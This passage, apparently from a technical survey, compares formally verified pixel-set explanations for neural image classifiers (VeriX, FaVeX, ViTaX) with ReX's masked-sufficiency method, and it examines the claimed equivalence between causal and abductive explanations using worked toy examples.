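This method fails even on the contrast detector. For the image $(0.5, 0.5)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the contrast can't exceed 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the empty set is sufficient. The detector computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. If only $a$ is free, each difference lies between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, so each neuron outputs at most 0.2 and the sum is at most 0.4. This proves that the algorithm can free $a$. If $b$ is free as well, each neuron can output up to 0.4, and adding the two ranges gives an upper limit of 0.8. This is above the threshold, so the verifier returns "unknown". The limit is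 too high because it adds the maximum outputs of two neurons that can never both be active.

If the algorithm treats "unknown" as a reason to keep the pixel, it returns $\{b\}$. This set is sufficient, because the verifier has proved that $a$ can be free, but it is not minimal, because $b$ could have been free too. In general, a verifier that never claims a false proof always leads to a sufficient set, but every "unknown" may add a pixel that isn't needed.

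A complete verifier can settle the question by splitting it into cases. If $a \ge b$, the second neuron outputs 0 and the contrast is at most 0.4. If $a < b$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the contrast is again at most 0.4. Most current verifiers split cases, but there can be too many cases to check, so in practice they run with a time limit, which makes even a complete verifier incomplete.

Wu and colleagues measured the difference by replacing Marabou's full search with DeepPoly, an incomplete method that bounds each neuron with linear functions of earlier ones. DeepPoly is enough for the contrast detector but leaves some queries undecided in larger networks. The average explanation of a digit grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. For traffic signs, the average rose only from 357.0 to 385.2 pixels and the time hardly changed. Wu and colleagues attribute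 the smaller increase to the smaller $\varepsilon$ used for the signs, which often makes the bounds tight enough without search.

With DeepPoly, the experiments also covered much larger networks at $\varepsilon = 3\%$. Explaining one image took about half an hour for a digit network with 50,960 ReLUs and almost two and a half hours for a sign network with 106,416. These explanations are provably sufficient, but it is not known how many of their pixels are necessary.

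### Proving sufficiency on a smaller network

Running the proof on a simplified copy of the network can save time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge neurons that behave similarly and record the error this might cause. Suppose one neuron outputs between 3 and 5 and feeds a score with weight 2, and another outputs between 3 and 4 and feeds the same score with weight 1. Together they contribute between 9 and 14. The simplified network drops both neurons and adds that range to the score. Its scores are therefore ranges that always contain the original network's scores.

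If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the class can't change in the original network either. A set that is sufficient for the simplified network is therefore sufficient for the original. The converse can fail, because the added ranges may make the scores overlap. For each pixel, the method does the following:

1. Try to prove on the simplified network that the pixel can be free. If this works, free it.
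2. If not, take the counterexample and run the original network on it. If the class changes there too, keep the pixel.
3. If the class doesn't change, the counterexample is a product of the merging. Split some of the merged neurons apart and try again.

In the worst case, step 3 continues until it restores the original network. The method therefore produces the same explanation as the ordinary deletion algorithm run in the same order, provided the verifier can resolve the remaining queries about the original network.

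Bassan and colleagues compared the two methods on digits, traffic signs and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They measured how long each method took to finish, and how large its explanation still was when they stopped the method early.

| Images | Time to finish, standard | Time to finish, merging | Stopped after | Size, standard | Size, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 408.7 | 204.4 |
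| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502.4 | 230.6 |

The method cuts the running time by 36% to 56%, but a traffic sign still takes almost three hours, and the saving doesn't change which networks it is practical to explain. The differences in size are larger because they come from unfinished runs, where the standard method still had many pixels left to try. Sizes varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of more than 230 pixels for the merging method on both CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs.

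Merging too many neurons is counterproductive. With the network fixed at 10% of its neurons, the digit explanations averaged 507.3 pixels after the same 100 seconds. The best fixed setting reported, 50%, averaged 285.5 pixels. Starting with a small network and restoring neurons as needed produced smaller explanations than any of these fixed settings.

Only 25% of the explanations from Anchors were sufficient for the digits, 3% for CIFAR-10 and 17% for the traffic signs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, so speed is still its main advantage.

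### From 20 neurons to 230,000

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reduces the computation needed for the whole series of tests rather than the size of the network. Its algorithm, FaVeX, first tries to free large batches of pixels. If a batch fails, FaVeX tries each half separately. By the superset property, a proof for a batch also covers every smaller group within it. Once a single pixel fails, FaVeX tests the remaining pixels one at a time, because they are more sensitive and batches of them rarely succeed.

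FaVeX also reuses work from earlier questions in two ways. Consecutive questions differ by only about one pixel, so the verifier can start with the cases it split last time. When FaVeX looks for a counterexample, it starts from the image that came closest to changing the class in the previous search and varies only the new pixel, which makes the search much smaller. This search might miss a counterexample, but it can't produce a false one, because FaVeX runs the network to confirm that the class has changed.

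The savings are large on small networks. The table gives averages over 100 images for networks with two hidden layers. One baseline tests pixels one at a time, as VeriX does, and the other tests them only by halving batches. All three methods use the same verifier and test pixels in the same order, so the differences come from the algorithm.

| ReLUs and images | $\varepsilon$ | Pixels kept | One at a time | Halving only | FaVeX |
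|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, digits | 0.1 | 70.9 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20, traffic signs | 0.05 | 352.3 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100, digits | 0.2 | 82.7 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100, traffic signs | 0.1 | 287.0 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204.2 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

The digit network in the first row has the same layer sizes as the one Wu and colleagues used for VeriX, and $\varepsilon$ is twice as large, but the explanations are less than half the size. A better pixel order accounts for only a little of the difference, since VeriX's own order still gives 91.3 pixels. A more likely reason is that De Palma and colleagues trained their network with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. That would support the idea that leftover random weights on uninformative pixels enlarge explanations.

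They also tried a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, trained to make its robustness easy to prove. The usual approach, which keeps a pixel whenever the verifier runs out of time, did poorly. With a limit of 60 seconds per test, it took four hours per digit and seven hours per CIFAR-10 photograph. It found no counterexamples, so every pixel in these explanations was kept because the verifier had run out of time.

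De Palma and colleagues therefore put unsettled pixels in a separate group and let their values change in all later tests. Letting more pixels change makes counterexamples easier to find, and finding one ends a test that might otherwise have run for the full minute.

| | Digits, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 16/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach: pixels kept | 452.0 | 730.7 |
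| of which have a counterexample | 0 | 0 |
| time | 4.0 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Unsettled pixels may move: pixels kept | 456.7 | 733.3 |
| of which have a counterexample | 207.3 | 467.0 |
| time | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours |

These averages cover only three images per dataset. The counterexamples also give only a limited guarantee. Let $C$ be the pixels with counterexamples and $U$ the unsettled ones. Fixing both groups is provably sufficient, while fixing only $C$ minus one of its pixels is provably insufficient, because that pixel's counterexample then applies. But the counterexample may also change pixels in $U$, so it doesn't show that the pixel is needed when all of $U$ is fixed.

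Nobody knows whether $C$ alone is sufficient. If it is, $C$ is a true subset-minimal explanation. Otherwise, some of the unsettled pixels are needed, and fixing those might make some pixels in $C$ unnecessary. In the contrast detector at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the verifier that adds up ranges would leave $b$ unsettled and $C$ empty, and the empty set is sufficient.

FaVeX's speed advantage is also smaller on this network. With unsettled pixels allowed to move, testing one pixel at a time took 7,980 seconds for a digit, and FaVeX took 4,447. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the times were 6,869 and 6,533 seconds, so FaVeX took 5% less time. Halving batches alone was slower than testing pixels individually because so many batches failed.

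### One rival class at a time

Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for "no passing". Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, therefore prove robustness against a single rival class chosen by the user. Their system, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly the rival's score responds to each one. It then looks for the longest run of pixels, starting with the most sensitive, that can all change by up to $\varepsilon$ without the rival's score reaching the predicted class's score.

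If a run of 100 pixels can safely vary, so can its first 50. ViTaX can therefore use binary search, testing the first half of the ranking, then the first quarter or three quarters depending on the result. For 784 pixels this takes about ten proofs instead of 784. Like the batches in FaVeX, the search relies on the superset property, not on value monotonicity.

Unlike a distance-restricted explanation, the result rules out only a change to the chosen rival class, so the stop sign might still be classified as "no passing". ViTaX also returns the pixels that may move, whereas VeriX returns those that must stay fixed. Fixing all the pixels outside ViTaX's set gives a sufficient set against the rival. This sufficient set may not be minimal, because the search stops at the first point in the ranking where the proof fails, and some pixels further down might also have been safe to free.

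This makes the published comparison with VeriX hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report average set sizes of 121.5 for ViTaX and 472.3 for VeriX on digits, and of 30.6 and 765.0 on traffic signs, and they treat smaller as better. But a small set from ViTaX means it proved only a few pixels safe to change, and the other 660 or so in a digit have to stay fixed. The times are easier to compare, although the two systems prove different things. ViTaX took 12 seconds per digit and 47 per sign, while VeriX took 700 and 1,536.

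Wang and colleagues also tested changes larger than $\varepsilon$. They kept the pixels in VeriX's explanations and replaced the others with pixels from images of the rival class. The network switched to the rival class in 1% of trials with digits and 7% with traffic signs. This doesn't contradict VeriX's proofs, which cover only changes up to $\varepsilon$.

ViTaX also ran on larger digit networks, including a ResNet with 693,802 parameters, in a little over a minute per image. These runs used a different solver, CP-Star, whose results may not all be strict proofs. Wang and colleagues compared several solvers on a smaller network. An exact solver found that an average of 129.7 pixels could safely change. Approx-Star, which can miss safe pixels but never produces a false proof, certified fewer, as expected, at 111.5. CP-Star certified 130.3. If the solvers ran on the same images and the exact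 one always finished, CP-Star must have accepted at least one set that the exact solver rejected.

The strongest results for large networks therefore all involve a compromise. VeriX with DeepPoly does not guarantee a minimal pixel set, FaVeX leaves hundreds of pixels undecided, and ViTaX considers only one rival class and may not provide a strict proof. De Palma and colleagues note that explanations still take on the order of an hour per image, even for networks trained to be easy to verify, and that these networks are small compared with many used in practice.

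The images are also small, mostly 28×28 or 32×32 pixels. A 224×224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and testing them one at a time with a limit of 60 seconds each could take 35 days. Binary search would need only about 16 tests, but each would require a proof about a network large enough to recognise photographs.

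## A ladybug that becomes a newt: pixel sets tested against one masked background

Provable explanations are slow to compute mainly because a proof has to cover every allowed filling. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, David Kelly and Hana Chockler test only one filling. They replace all the pixels outside a chosen set with a fixed masking value and run the classifier once on the result, which takes a fraction of a second even for a large photograph.

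Kelly and Chockler's main example is a photograph that a ResNet50 labels "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. The model gives the same label to a small set of the photograph's pixels on a masked background. When they uncover a few more pixels, the label changes to "eft", a young newt. It returns to "ladybug" when every pixel is uncovered. The figure caption gives the number of added pixels as 10 and the text as 20, but either number is less than 0.04% of a 224×224 image.

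Every visible pixel here has its original value, unlike in the pixel and patch attacks described earlier, which put new colours into an image. The label changes only because more of the photograph is visible.

### One filling instead of all of them

Let $v_X$ be the image that keeps the pixels in $X$ at their values in $v$ and sets all the others to the masking value. The set $X$ is *masked-sufficient* if

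$$\kappa(v_X) = \kappa(v)$$

Kelly and Chockler define an explanation as a subset-minimal set of this kind. If the classifier already assigns the right class to the fully masked image, the empty set is the only explanation.

If pixels can take the masking value, every sufficient set is also masked-sufficient, because sufficiency requires the class to stay the same under every filling, including $v_X$. The converse is false: the eft image agrees with the photograph on every pixel of the small ladybug set but has a different class, so that set is not sufficient and can't be an AXp.

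Chockler, Kelly and colleagues defend the narrower test in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2026). They argue that requiring a set to work whatever values the other pixels take gives much less intuitive results for images, and they cite Anchors' results on images as evidence. Kelly and Chockler claim only that their own sets show which pixels are enough for the model, not that the sets are easier for people to interpret.

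The ladybug also shows that masked sufficiency lacks the superset property. The earlier proof of that property worked because every image considered for a larger set had already been considered for the smaller one. Masked sufficiency depends on only one image per set, and the image $v_{X'}$ for a larger set $X'$ usually differs from $v_X$, so the class of $v_X$ doesn't determine the class of $v_{X'}$.

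Kelly and Chockler call a classifier "monotonic" if a pixel set with masked sufficiency always keeps it when more pixels are uncovered, and they conclude that image classifiers are not monotonic. They also define a monotonic classifier as one with value monotonicity. The two properties are connected only for some masking values.

### How ReX chooses the pixels

A 224×224 photograph has $2^{50176}$ sets of pixels, so trying them all is impossible. Kelly and Chockler use a tool called ReX, which first ranks the pixels by their *responsibility* for the class. Chockler and colleagues define a pixel's responsibility as $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel. If no explanation contains it, its responsibility is 0. Computing this exactly is intractable, so ReX estimates it from larger parts of the image:

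1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles. Mask different combinations of them and run the classifier on each result, which takes 14 runs.
2. Score each rectangle's responsibility using the combinations that keep the class.
3. Take the smallest combination that keeps the class and cut its rectangles into four again, one at a time, while the others stay visible. Stop when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same score.
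4. Repeat this from 20 different random starting cuts and average the scores of each pixel.
5. Start with a fully masked image and uncover the pixels in order, highest score first, until the original class returns.

Suppose the classifier needs both left-hand quarters of a photograph to recognise a bus. The paper's definition gives each quarter a responsibility of 1/2. Its pseudocode uses a different formula, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other parts that must be masked before masking this one changes the class. If masking either left-hand quarter alone changes the class, the pseudocode gives both quarters 1. When two quarters are each enough on their own, the definition gives them 1 and the pseudocode gives them 1/2.

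These scores only determine the order in which ReX uncovers pixels. A poor order makes the final set larger, but the set is still masked-sufficient, because ReX has run the classifier on the image with only those pixels uncovered.

The set may not be minimal, however. If a useless pixel ranks above a decisive one, ReX includes both and stops. Chockler and colleagues say the sets are very close to minimal on real images. They report that the sets average 3–5% of the image and are smaller than those from other tools that don't use the model's internals. This shows that the ranking is comparatively good, but not how much smaller a masked-sufficient set could be.

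The search also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles. Chockler and colleagues accept that this assumption can fail, especially for images designed to fool a classifier, but say they don't encounter such failures in practice. With this shortcut, the number of classifier runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels.

### Seconds per photograph

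ReX uses only the classifier's outputs, without gradients or access to the network's layers, and does not assume monotonicity. It therefore works on ordinary ImageNet models, which are far beyond what the solvers that proved pixel sets sufficient for handwritten digits can handle.

Kelly and Chockler tested a ResNet50, a MobileNet and the vision transformer Swin_t on about 4,000 ImageNet photographs and on the PASCAL VOC and ECSSD collections. On an A100 graphics processor, an image took about 6 seconds for the ResNet50 and MobileNet and about 16 seconds for Swin_t. FaVeX took almost two hours for a 32×32 photograph, although its proofs cover far more than one filling.

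The experiments also compared ReX with LIME and Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal layers to highlight important regions. Neither tool returns a masked-sufficient set, so Kelly and Chockler ranked the pixels by each tool's importance scores and uncovered them in that order to find one. The sets averaged 2,173 pixels (about 4% of the image) with ReX's ranking and 7,036.5 pixels (about 14%) with LIME's. Grad-CAM's ranking did almost as well as ReX's on the ResNet50, averaging 2,561.1 pixels, but on Swin_t its sets averaged 30,464.6 pixels, about 61% of the image.

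Chockler and colleagues made a similar comparison with a partly different set of models. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photograph that each ranking needed. KernelSHAP estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the output.

| Ranking | ResNet50 | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
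| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX's advantage is less consistent when methods are compared by how much of each pixel set lies inside a human-drawn outline of the object. For the ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC, 64% of ReX's set was inside the outline, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and 30% for LIME. On ECSSD, ReX had the lowest share at 62%, compared with 67% for Grad-CAM and 65% for LIME.

### A washbasin at 4% confidence

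A classifier outputs the label with the highest confidence, but with a thousand classes even that confidence can be very low. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. ReX finds a very small masked-sufficient set, but the network's confidence in "washbasin" for that set is only 0.04.

They therefore introduce a threshold $\delta$. A set qualifies only if the classifier gives it the right class with at least $\delta$ times its confidence on the whole photograph. For the washbasin, $\delta = 0.5$ requires a confidence of at least 0.3, and $\delta = 1$ requires at least 0.6.

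In addition to this threshold, they require that masking the set in the original photograph change the class. They call a minimal set that meets both conditions a *complete* explanation. The complete explanation for the washbasin has a confidence of 0.757, and masking it changes the network's label to "toilet seat". Masking the one for the ladybug changes the label to "leaf beetle".

The washbasin's complete explanation has a higher confidence than the whole photograph, so some of the remaining pixels must lower it. ReX had to uncover 82% of the image to bring the confidence back to 0.6. Across the experiments, matching the original confidence took about 53% of the image on average.

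Some networks are often more confident when shown part of a photograph than when shown all of it. Chockler and colleagues uncovered each photograph in ReX's order, averaged the confidence as they went, and divided that average by the confidence for the complete photograph. For ResNet50, the ratio was 1.11 on ImageNet and 1.22 on PASCAL VOC. For ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-Large, it was below 1 on both datasets.

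A confidence threshold doesn't ensure that a set shows the right object. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) describe a photograph of a tennis player that a ResNet50 labels "racket". Two masked-sufficient sets include part of the racket and have confidences of about 0.23. A third shows only part of the player's shorts and has a confidence of 0.25. Any threshold low enough to admit the sets with the racket also admits the one with the shorts.

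The MULTEX tool searches the responsibility map for several non-overlapping pixel sets. With no confidence threshold, it found at least two such sets for 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs. When each set had to reach 90% of the original confidence, the share fell to 48%. A user who sees only the set with the racket could easily miss the network's reliance on the shorts.

### Different models and different backgrounds

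The size of a masked-sufficient set depends heavily on the network. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet images with 15 models, three from each of five families.

| Family | Average share of the image |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0–8.1% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% |

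The sets also lie in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixel in common. They compared the most accurate models from the five families, and the average overlap between pairs ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Differences in size explain some of the low overlap, since a set covering 5% of an image and one covering 23% can't score above about 0.36. But the ConvNeXt and EVA models have sets of similar size, and their overlap was still only 0.29.

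Pixel sets were slightly larger for wrong labels than for correct ones, by about 2.6 percentage points of the image after adjusting for differences between models. The gap is too small to help much in spotting errors.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small sets of the largest models may be a sign of overfitting, but set size may also reflect how well a network handles masking. Almost every image that ReX creates is unlike the training photographs, and a network that handles such images badly will need more of the original to return the right label. We therefore can't use set size alone to distinguish how much evidence a network needs from how much the masked background disturbs it.

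The choice of background also limits which pixels can appear in an explanation. A pixel that already has the masking value never belongs to a subset-minimal set, because masking it changes nothing. With a black mask, an explanation of a white 1 on a black background can contain only pixels of the stroke. With a white mask, it can't contain any fully white pixel. The solver-proved explanations of the 1 included black background pixels to rule out a 3. Masking with black never produces that 3, so testing sufficiency with a black mask can't show that the background matters.

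Kelly and Chockler allow the mask to vary from pixel to pixel, so one could place a set of pixels over another photograph. But in their experiments they always set masked pixels to 0. Kelly and colleagues also used 0 and suggested that other backgrounds might affect some models more than others, though they did not test this.

Masking is less suitable for labels that indicate an absence. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) make this point about brain scans classified as "no tumour" in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. If the classifier also assigns that label to a fully masked scan, the explanation is the empty set, which gives a doctor no information about the patient.

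### Three pixels and an odd count

Without the superset property, showing that a set is minimal is much harder. A *parity* classifier with three black-and-white pixels illustrates this. It returns "odd" if an odd number of pixels are white and "even" otherwise. The image is $(1,1,1)$, which is odd, and the masking value is 0.

| Visible pixels | White pixels in the masked image | Class | Masked-sufficient? |
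|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | even | no |
| any one | 1 | odd | yes |
| any two | 2 | even | no |
| all three | 3 | odd | yes |

The deletion algorithm starts with all three pixels. Removing any one of them leaves a pair that is not masked-sufficient, so the algorithm returns the full set. But each pixel is masked-sufficient on its own, so the full set is not subset-minimal.

For ordinary sufficiency, checking single deletions is enough to show that a sufficient set is subset-minimal, because every superset of a sufficient set is also sufficient (the superset property). Here, $\{a\}$ is masked-sufficient but the larger sets $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ are not, so checking single deletions can't show that a masked-sufficient set is subset-minimal.

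Removing two pixels at a time would solve this case, but not others. Suppose a classifier checks whether the number of white pixels leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by three. An image with four white pixels passes. It fails if one or two of them are removed, but passes again if three are removed, because one white pixel is left. For any fixed limit on how many pixels the algorithm removes at once, there is a similar classifier that requires removing more.

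A single pass of the deletion algorithm may even leave a pixel that could be removed on its own. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" if $r$ is white, except when $q$ is white and $p$ is black. For the image with all three pixels white, the algorithm first tries to remove $p$, but $q$ and $r$ without $p$ give "no", so it keeps $p$. It then removes $q$ and keeps $r$. The result is $\{p,r\}$, although $r$ alone gives "yes". A second pass would remove $p$, but no number of passes helps with the parity classifier.

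Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set is a subset-minimal masked-sufficient set is coNP-complete, even when the classifier runs quickly. A simplified version of their argument starts with a logical formula that is false when all its variables are true. Each variable becomes a pixel, white for true and black for false. The classifier returns "yes" only if every pixel is white or the formula is true. For the all-white image with a black mask, the full set of pixels is minimal exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. Checking minimality is therefore as hard as checking that a formula can never be true.

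Confirming that an AXp with $k$ pixels is minimal takes only $k$ sufficiency tests, but each test can be computationally hard. With masking, each test takes one run of the classifier, but confirming minimality may require testing exponentially many subsets.

ReX avoids the deletion problem on the parity classifier because it adds pixels, and the first one it uncovers is enough. But its search can still go wrong when the superset property fails. It discards combinations of rectangles that lose the class, which would be safe if a failing combination could never contain a masked-sufficient set. In the parity example, every pair of pixels fails although each pixel passes alone, so ReX could discard a region that contains a very small explanation.

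The duality between explanations and changes also fails. Kelly and Chockler note that a masked-sufficient set can share no pixels with a set whose masking changes the class. In the parity example, showing only $a$ gives "odd", while masking only $b$ gives "even". Masking any one of the three pixels changes the class, so counting flips as before would give a lower bound of three pixels per explanation, but each explanation has only one.

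### When value monotonicity gives the superset property

If the classifier is value monotone and the masking value is the darkest a pixel can take, the superset property holds for masked sufficiency. Let $X$ be masked-sufficient and let $X'$ contain $X$. Uncovering a pixel can then only brighten it or leave it unchanged, so

$$v_X \le v_{X'} \le v$$

Value monotonicity puts the classes in the same order:

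$$\kappa(v_X) \preccurlyeq \kappa(v_{X'}) \preccurlyeq \kappa(v)$$

The two outer classes are equal because $X$ is masked-sufficient. The class in the middle must therefore be the same, so $X'$ is also masked-sufficient. The same proof works with the brightest value as the mask if the inequalities are reversed. For such a classifier, one pass of the deletion algorithm does return a subset-minimal masked-sufficient set.

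The proof fails for a grey mask because uncovering a pixel may brighten or darken it. One example is the monotone classifier that returns "light" if $a+b$ exceeds 0.8, with the image $(0.9, 0.2)$ and a masking value of 0.5.

| Visible pixels | Masked image | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | light |
| $b$ | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.7 | dark |
| $a$ and $b$ | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.1 | light |

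The class changes and then returns, as it does for the ladybug, although this classifier is value monotone.

The ladybug example shows that the superset property fails for masked sufficiency on a real network, but it doesn't settle whether that network, a ResNet50, is value monotone. If the mask were black, the example would prove that it isn't, because each step from the small pixel set to the set labelled "eft" to the whole photograph would only brighten the image, and no order of the classes allows a change from "ladybug" to "eft" and back. But Kelly and colleagues explain that ReX applies its mask value of 0 after the image has been preprocessed, so the mask isn't necessarily black. The usual preprocessing for ImageNet models subtracts an average colour, which makes 0 roughly a mid-grey. Repeating the experiment with a black mask could settle the question, since any label that changed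 and then returned would prove that the network isn't value monotone.

The superset property can also hold for a particular image when the classifier is not value monotone. With a black mask, the contrast detector labels every masked version of $(0.5, 0.5)$ as flat, so every set of pixels passes. For the white image $(1,1)$, the property fails because the fully masked image is flat, uncovering one pixel creates an edge, and uncovering both makes it flat again.

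Even for a value-monotone classifier, a black mask provides only one of the two runs that findAXp needs. For the student with an A, the answer is still {quiz, exam}. Another student has 8 for the quiz, exam and homework and no project, which earns a B. With the other marks set to 0, the quiz and exam alone give a score of 7.2, which is still a B, so the pair is masked-sufficient. But it is not sufficient, because a project mark of 10 would raise the grade to an A.

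## The proposed equivalence of causal and abductive explanations

In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler claim that causal explanations are equivalent to abductive ones and that ReX can approximate them in seconds for any image classifier. Both claims have some merit, but they concern different sets of pixels. The equivalence holds for sets tested against every possible image, while ReX tests a set against one masked background.

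### Contexts and causes

The definitions come from the theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to identify what caused a particular event. The theory describes a situation using variables and equations that show how some variables determine others. A *context* gives values to the variables that the equations don't determine, and the equations then determine the rest. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of the value it would otherwise have.

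*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) treats an image classifier as a two-layer causal model in which the context determines every pixel and the pixels determine the class. Each context therefore corresponds to one image, and an intervention overwrites some of that image's pixels. The model omits the network's internal layers.

Halpern defines an explanation relative to a set $\mathcal{K}$ of contexts. For an image $v$ with class $c$, the pixels in $X$, at their values in $v$, explain the class if they meet four conditions:

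1. Overwriting any image in $\mathcal{K}$ with these pixels gives an image of class $c$.
2. In every image in $\mathcal{K}$ that already has these pixel values and class $c$, at least one pixel of $X$ is part of an actual cause of the class.
3. No proper subset of $X$ meets the first two conditions.
4. At least one image in $\mathcal{K}$ already has these pixel values and class $c$.

If the pixels don't influence one another, an actual cause of the class is a CXp, i.e. a subset-minimal set of pixels that could be changed so that the class changes.

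Chockler and Halpern illustrate the second condition with an election in which three people, A, B and C, may vote for a candidate and one vote is enough to win. A's vote explains the victory because the candidate wins in every context in which A votes. If A and C vote and B does not, the actual cause is the pair of votes, since both would have to change for the candidate to lose. A's vote is part of this cause, which is all the condition requires. An earlier adaptation by Mothilal and colleagues required the explanation to contain a whole cause, which left all three votes together as the only explanation. The same holds for a classifier that returns 1 if any of three pixels is on.

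For image classifiers, the second condition is usually redundant. Chockler and Halpern prove that it follows from the others if the pixels are independent, every combination of pixel values occurs in some context, and some image has a different class. When $\mathcal{K}$ contains every image, the definition then requires only that $X$ always forces the class and that no proper subset of $X$ does.

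They call independence a nontrivial assumption that is generally false in practice, because pixels that show a cat's ear make it likely that other pixels show an eye. Chockler and colleagues later defended the assumption as accurate, since covering part of an image doesn't change the rest. The later view seems right for explaining a classifier, because a classifier can run on any combination of pixel values. The link between ears and eyes affects only which combinations are likely to occur.

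### One masked image, all partial maskings, all pixel values

Kelly and Chockler mostly use a simpler model, where each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. A context is then a choice of which pixels to mask. This gives three sets of contexts $\mathcal{K}$ to compare: the fully masked image alone, every partial masking of the original, and every image in the feature space.

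Causal and abductive explanations are not the same for the contrast detector, which outputs "edge" if two pixels differ by more than 0.5. Let the image be $(0.8, 0.4)$, which is flat, and let the mask be black.

| Contexts | Images to test with $f$ free pixels | Explanation of $(0.8, 0.4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| fully masked image | 1 | $\emptyset$ |
| all partial maskings | $2^f$ | $\{b\}$ |
| all pixel values, $g$ grey levels | $g^f$ | $\{a,b\}$ |

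The fully masked image $(0,0)$ is flat, so the empty set passes the first test. It fails the second because masking only $b$ gives $(0.8, 0)$, which is an edge. If $b$ stays visible, masking can produce only $(0, 0.4)$ and $(0.8, 0.4)$, which are both flat. But $a$ can also take the value 1, which is neither its original value nor the mask value, and $(1, 0.4)$ is an edge. Only fixing both pixels guarantees that the image stays flat.

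The gaps between the three tests are enormous for a photograph. ReX's sets averaged 2,173 pixels, which leaves 48,003 pixels of a 224×224 image masked. There are $2^{48003}$ ways to choose which of those to uncover, and about $2^{1152072}$ ways to fill them with 24-bit colours.

The choice of contexts also determines whether the superset property holds. Suppose $\mathcal{K}$ is closed under restoring pixels to their original values. Let $X$ be sufficient relative to $\mathcal{K}$ and let $X'$ contain $X$. Overwriting an image in $\mathcal{K}$ with $X'$ is the same as restoring the extra pixels and then overwriting the result with $X$. Restoring the extra pixels gives an image in $\mathcal{K}$, so overwriting it with $X$ gives class $c$, and $X'$ is also sufficient. The set of all partial maskings and the set of all images are both closed in this way. The set containing only the fully masked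 image is not, because uncovering a pixel gives an image outside it. The deletion algorithm therefore works for the second and third kinds of explanation on any classifier, although each of its tests may be infeasible.

The fully masked image alone doesn't fit Halpern's definition of an explanation either, because his fourth condition requires some context in which the chosen pixels already have their original values, and the fully masked image hides them. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that his explanations, which are defined over a set of contexts, don't suit their purpose, and they relate masked-sufficient sets to actual causes instead.

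### The equivalence and ReX's output

Kelly and Chockler claim in Lemma 4.5 that explanations relative to all possible contexts are exactly the AXps. This holds because overwriting the pixels in $X$ of any image with their values in $v$ produces an image that agrees with $v$ on $X$. Every image that agrees with $v$ on $X$ arises in this way, since overwriting leaves it unchanged. So requiring that overwriting always gives class $c$ is the same as requiring that $X$ is sufficient, and both definitions also require $X$ to be subset-minimal.

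The lemma holds only if "all possible contexts" means all images. Kelly and Chockler switch to a model with that meaning before they state the lemma, and in it each variable can take every value of its feature. If the phrase meant all settings of the visible-or-masked variables, the lemma would be false, because $\{b\}$ would be an explanation of the contrast detector's output on $(0.8, 0.4)$, where the only AXp is $\{a,b\}$.

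ReX outputs a different kind of set. Kelly and Chockler say their algorithm approximates explanations over all partial maskings, but at each step it runs the classifier on only two images: the highest-ranked pixels on a masked background, and the original with those pixels masked. It does not test the other partial maskings or other colours.

The small ladybug set is not an AXp, because the eft image is a filling that is a counterexample. The eft image is also a partial masking, so the set isn't an explanation over all partial maskings either.

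If uncovering pixels never changed the class back, ReX's sets would remain sufficient under every partial masking. They could still fail to be AXps, as with the student whose B depended on having no project. Masking left that student's mark at its original value, so no partial masking could show the effect of a higher mark.

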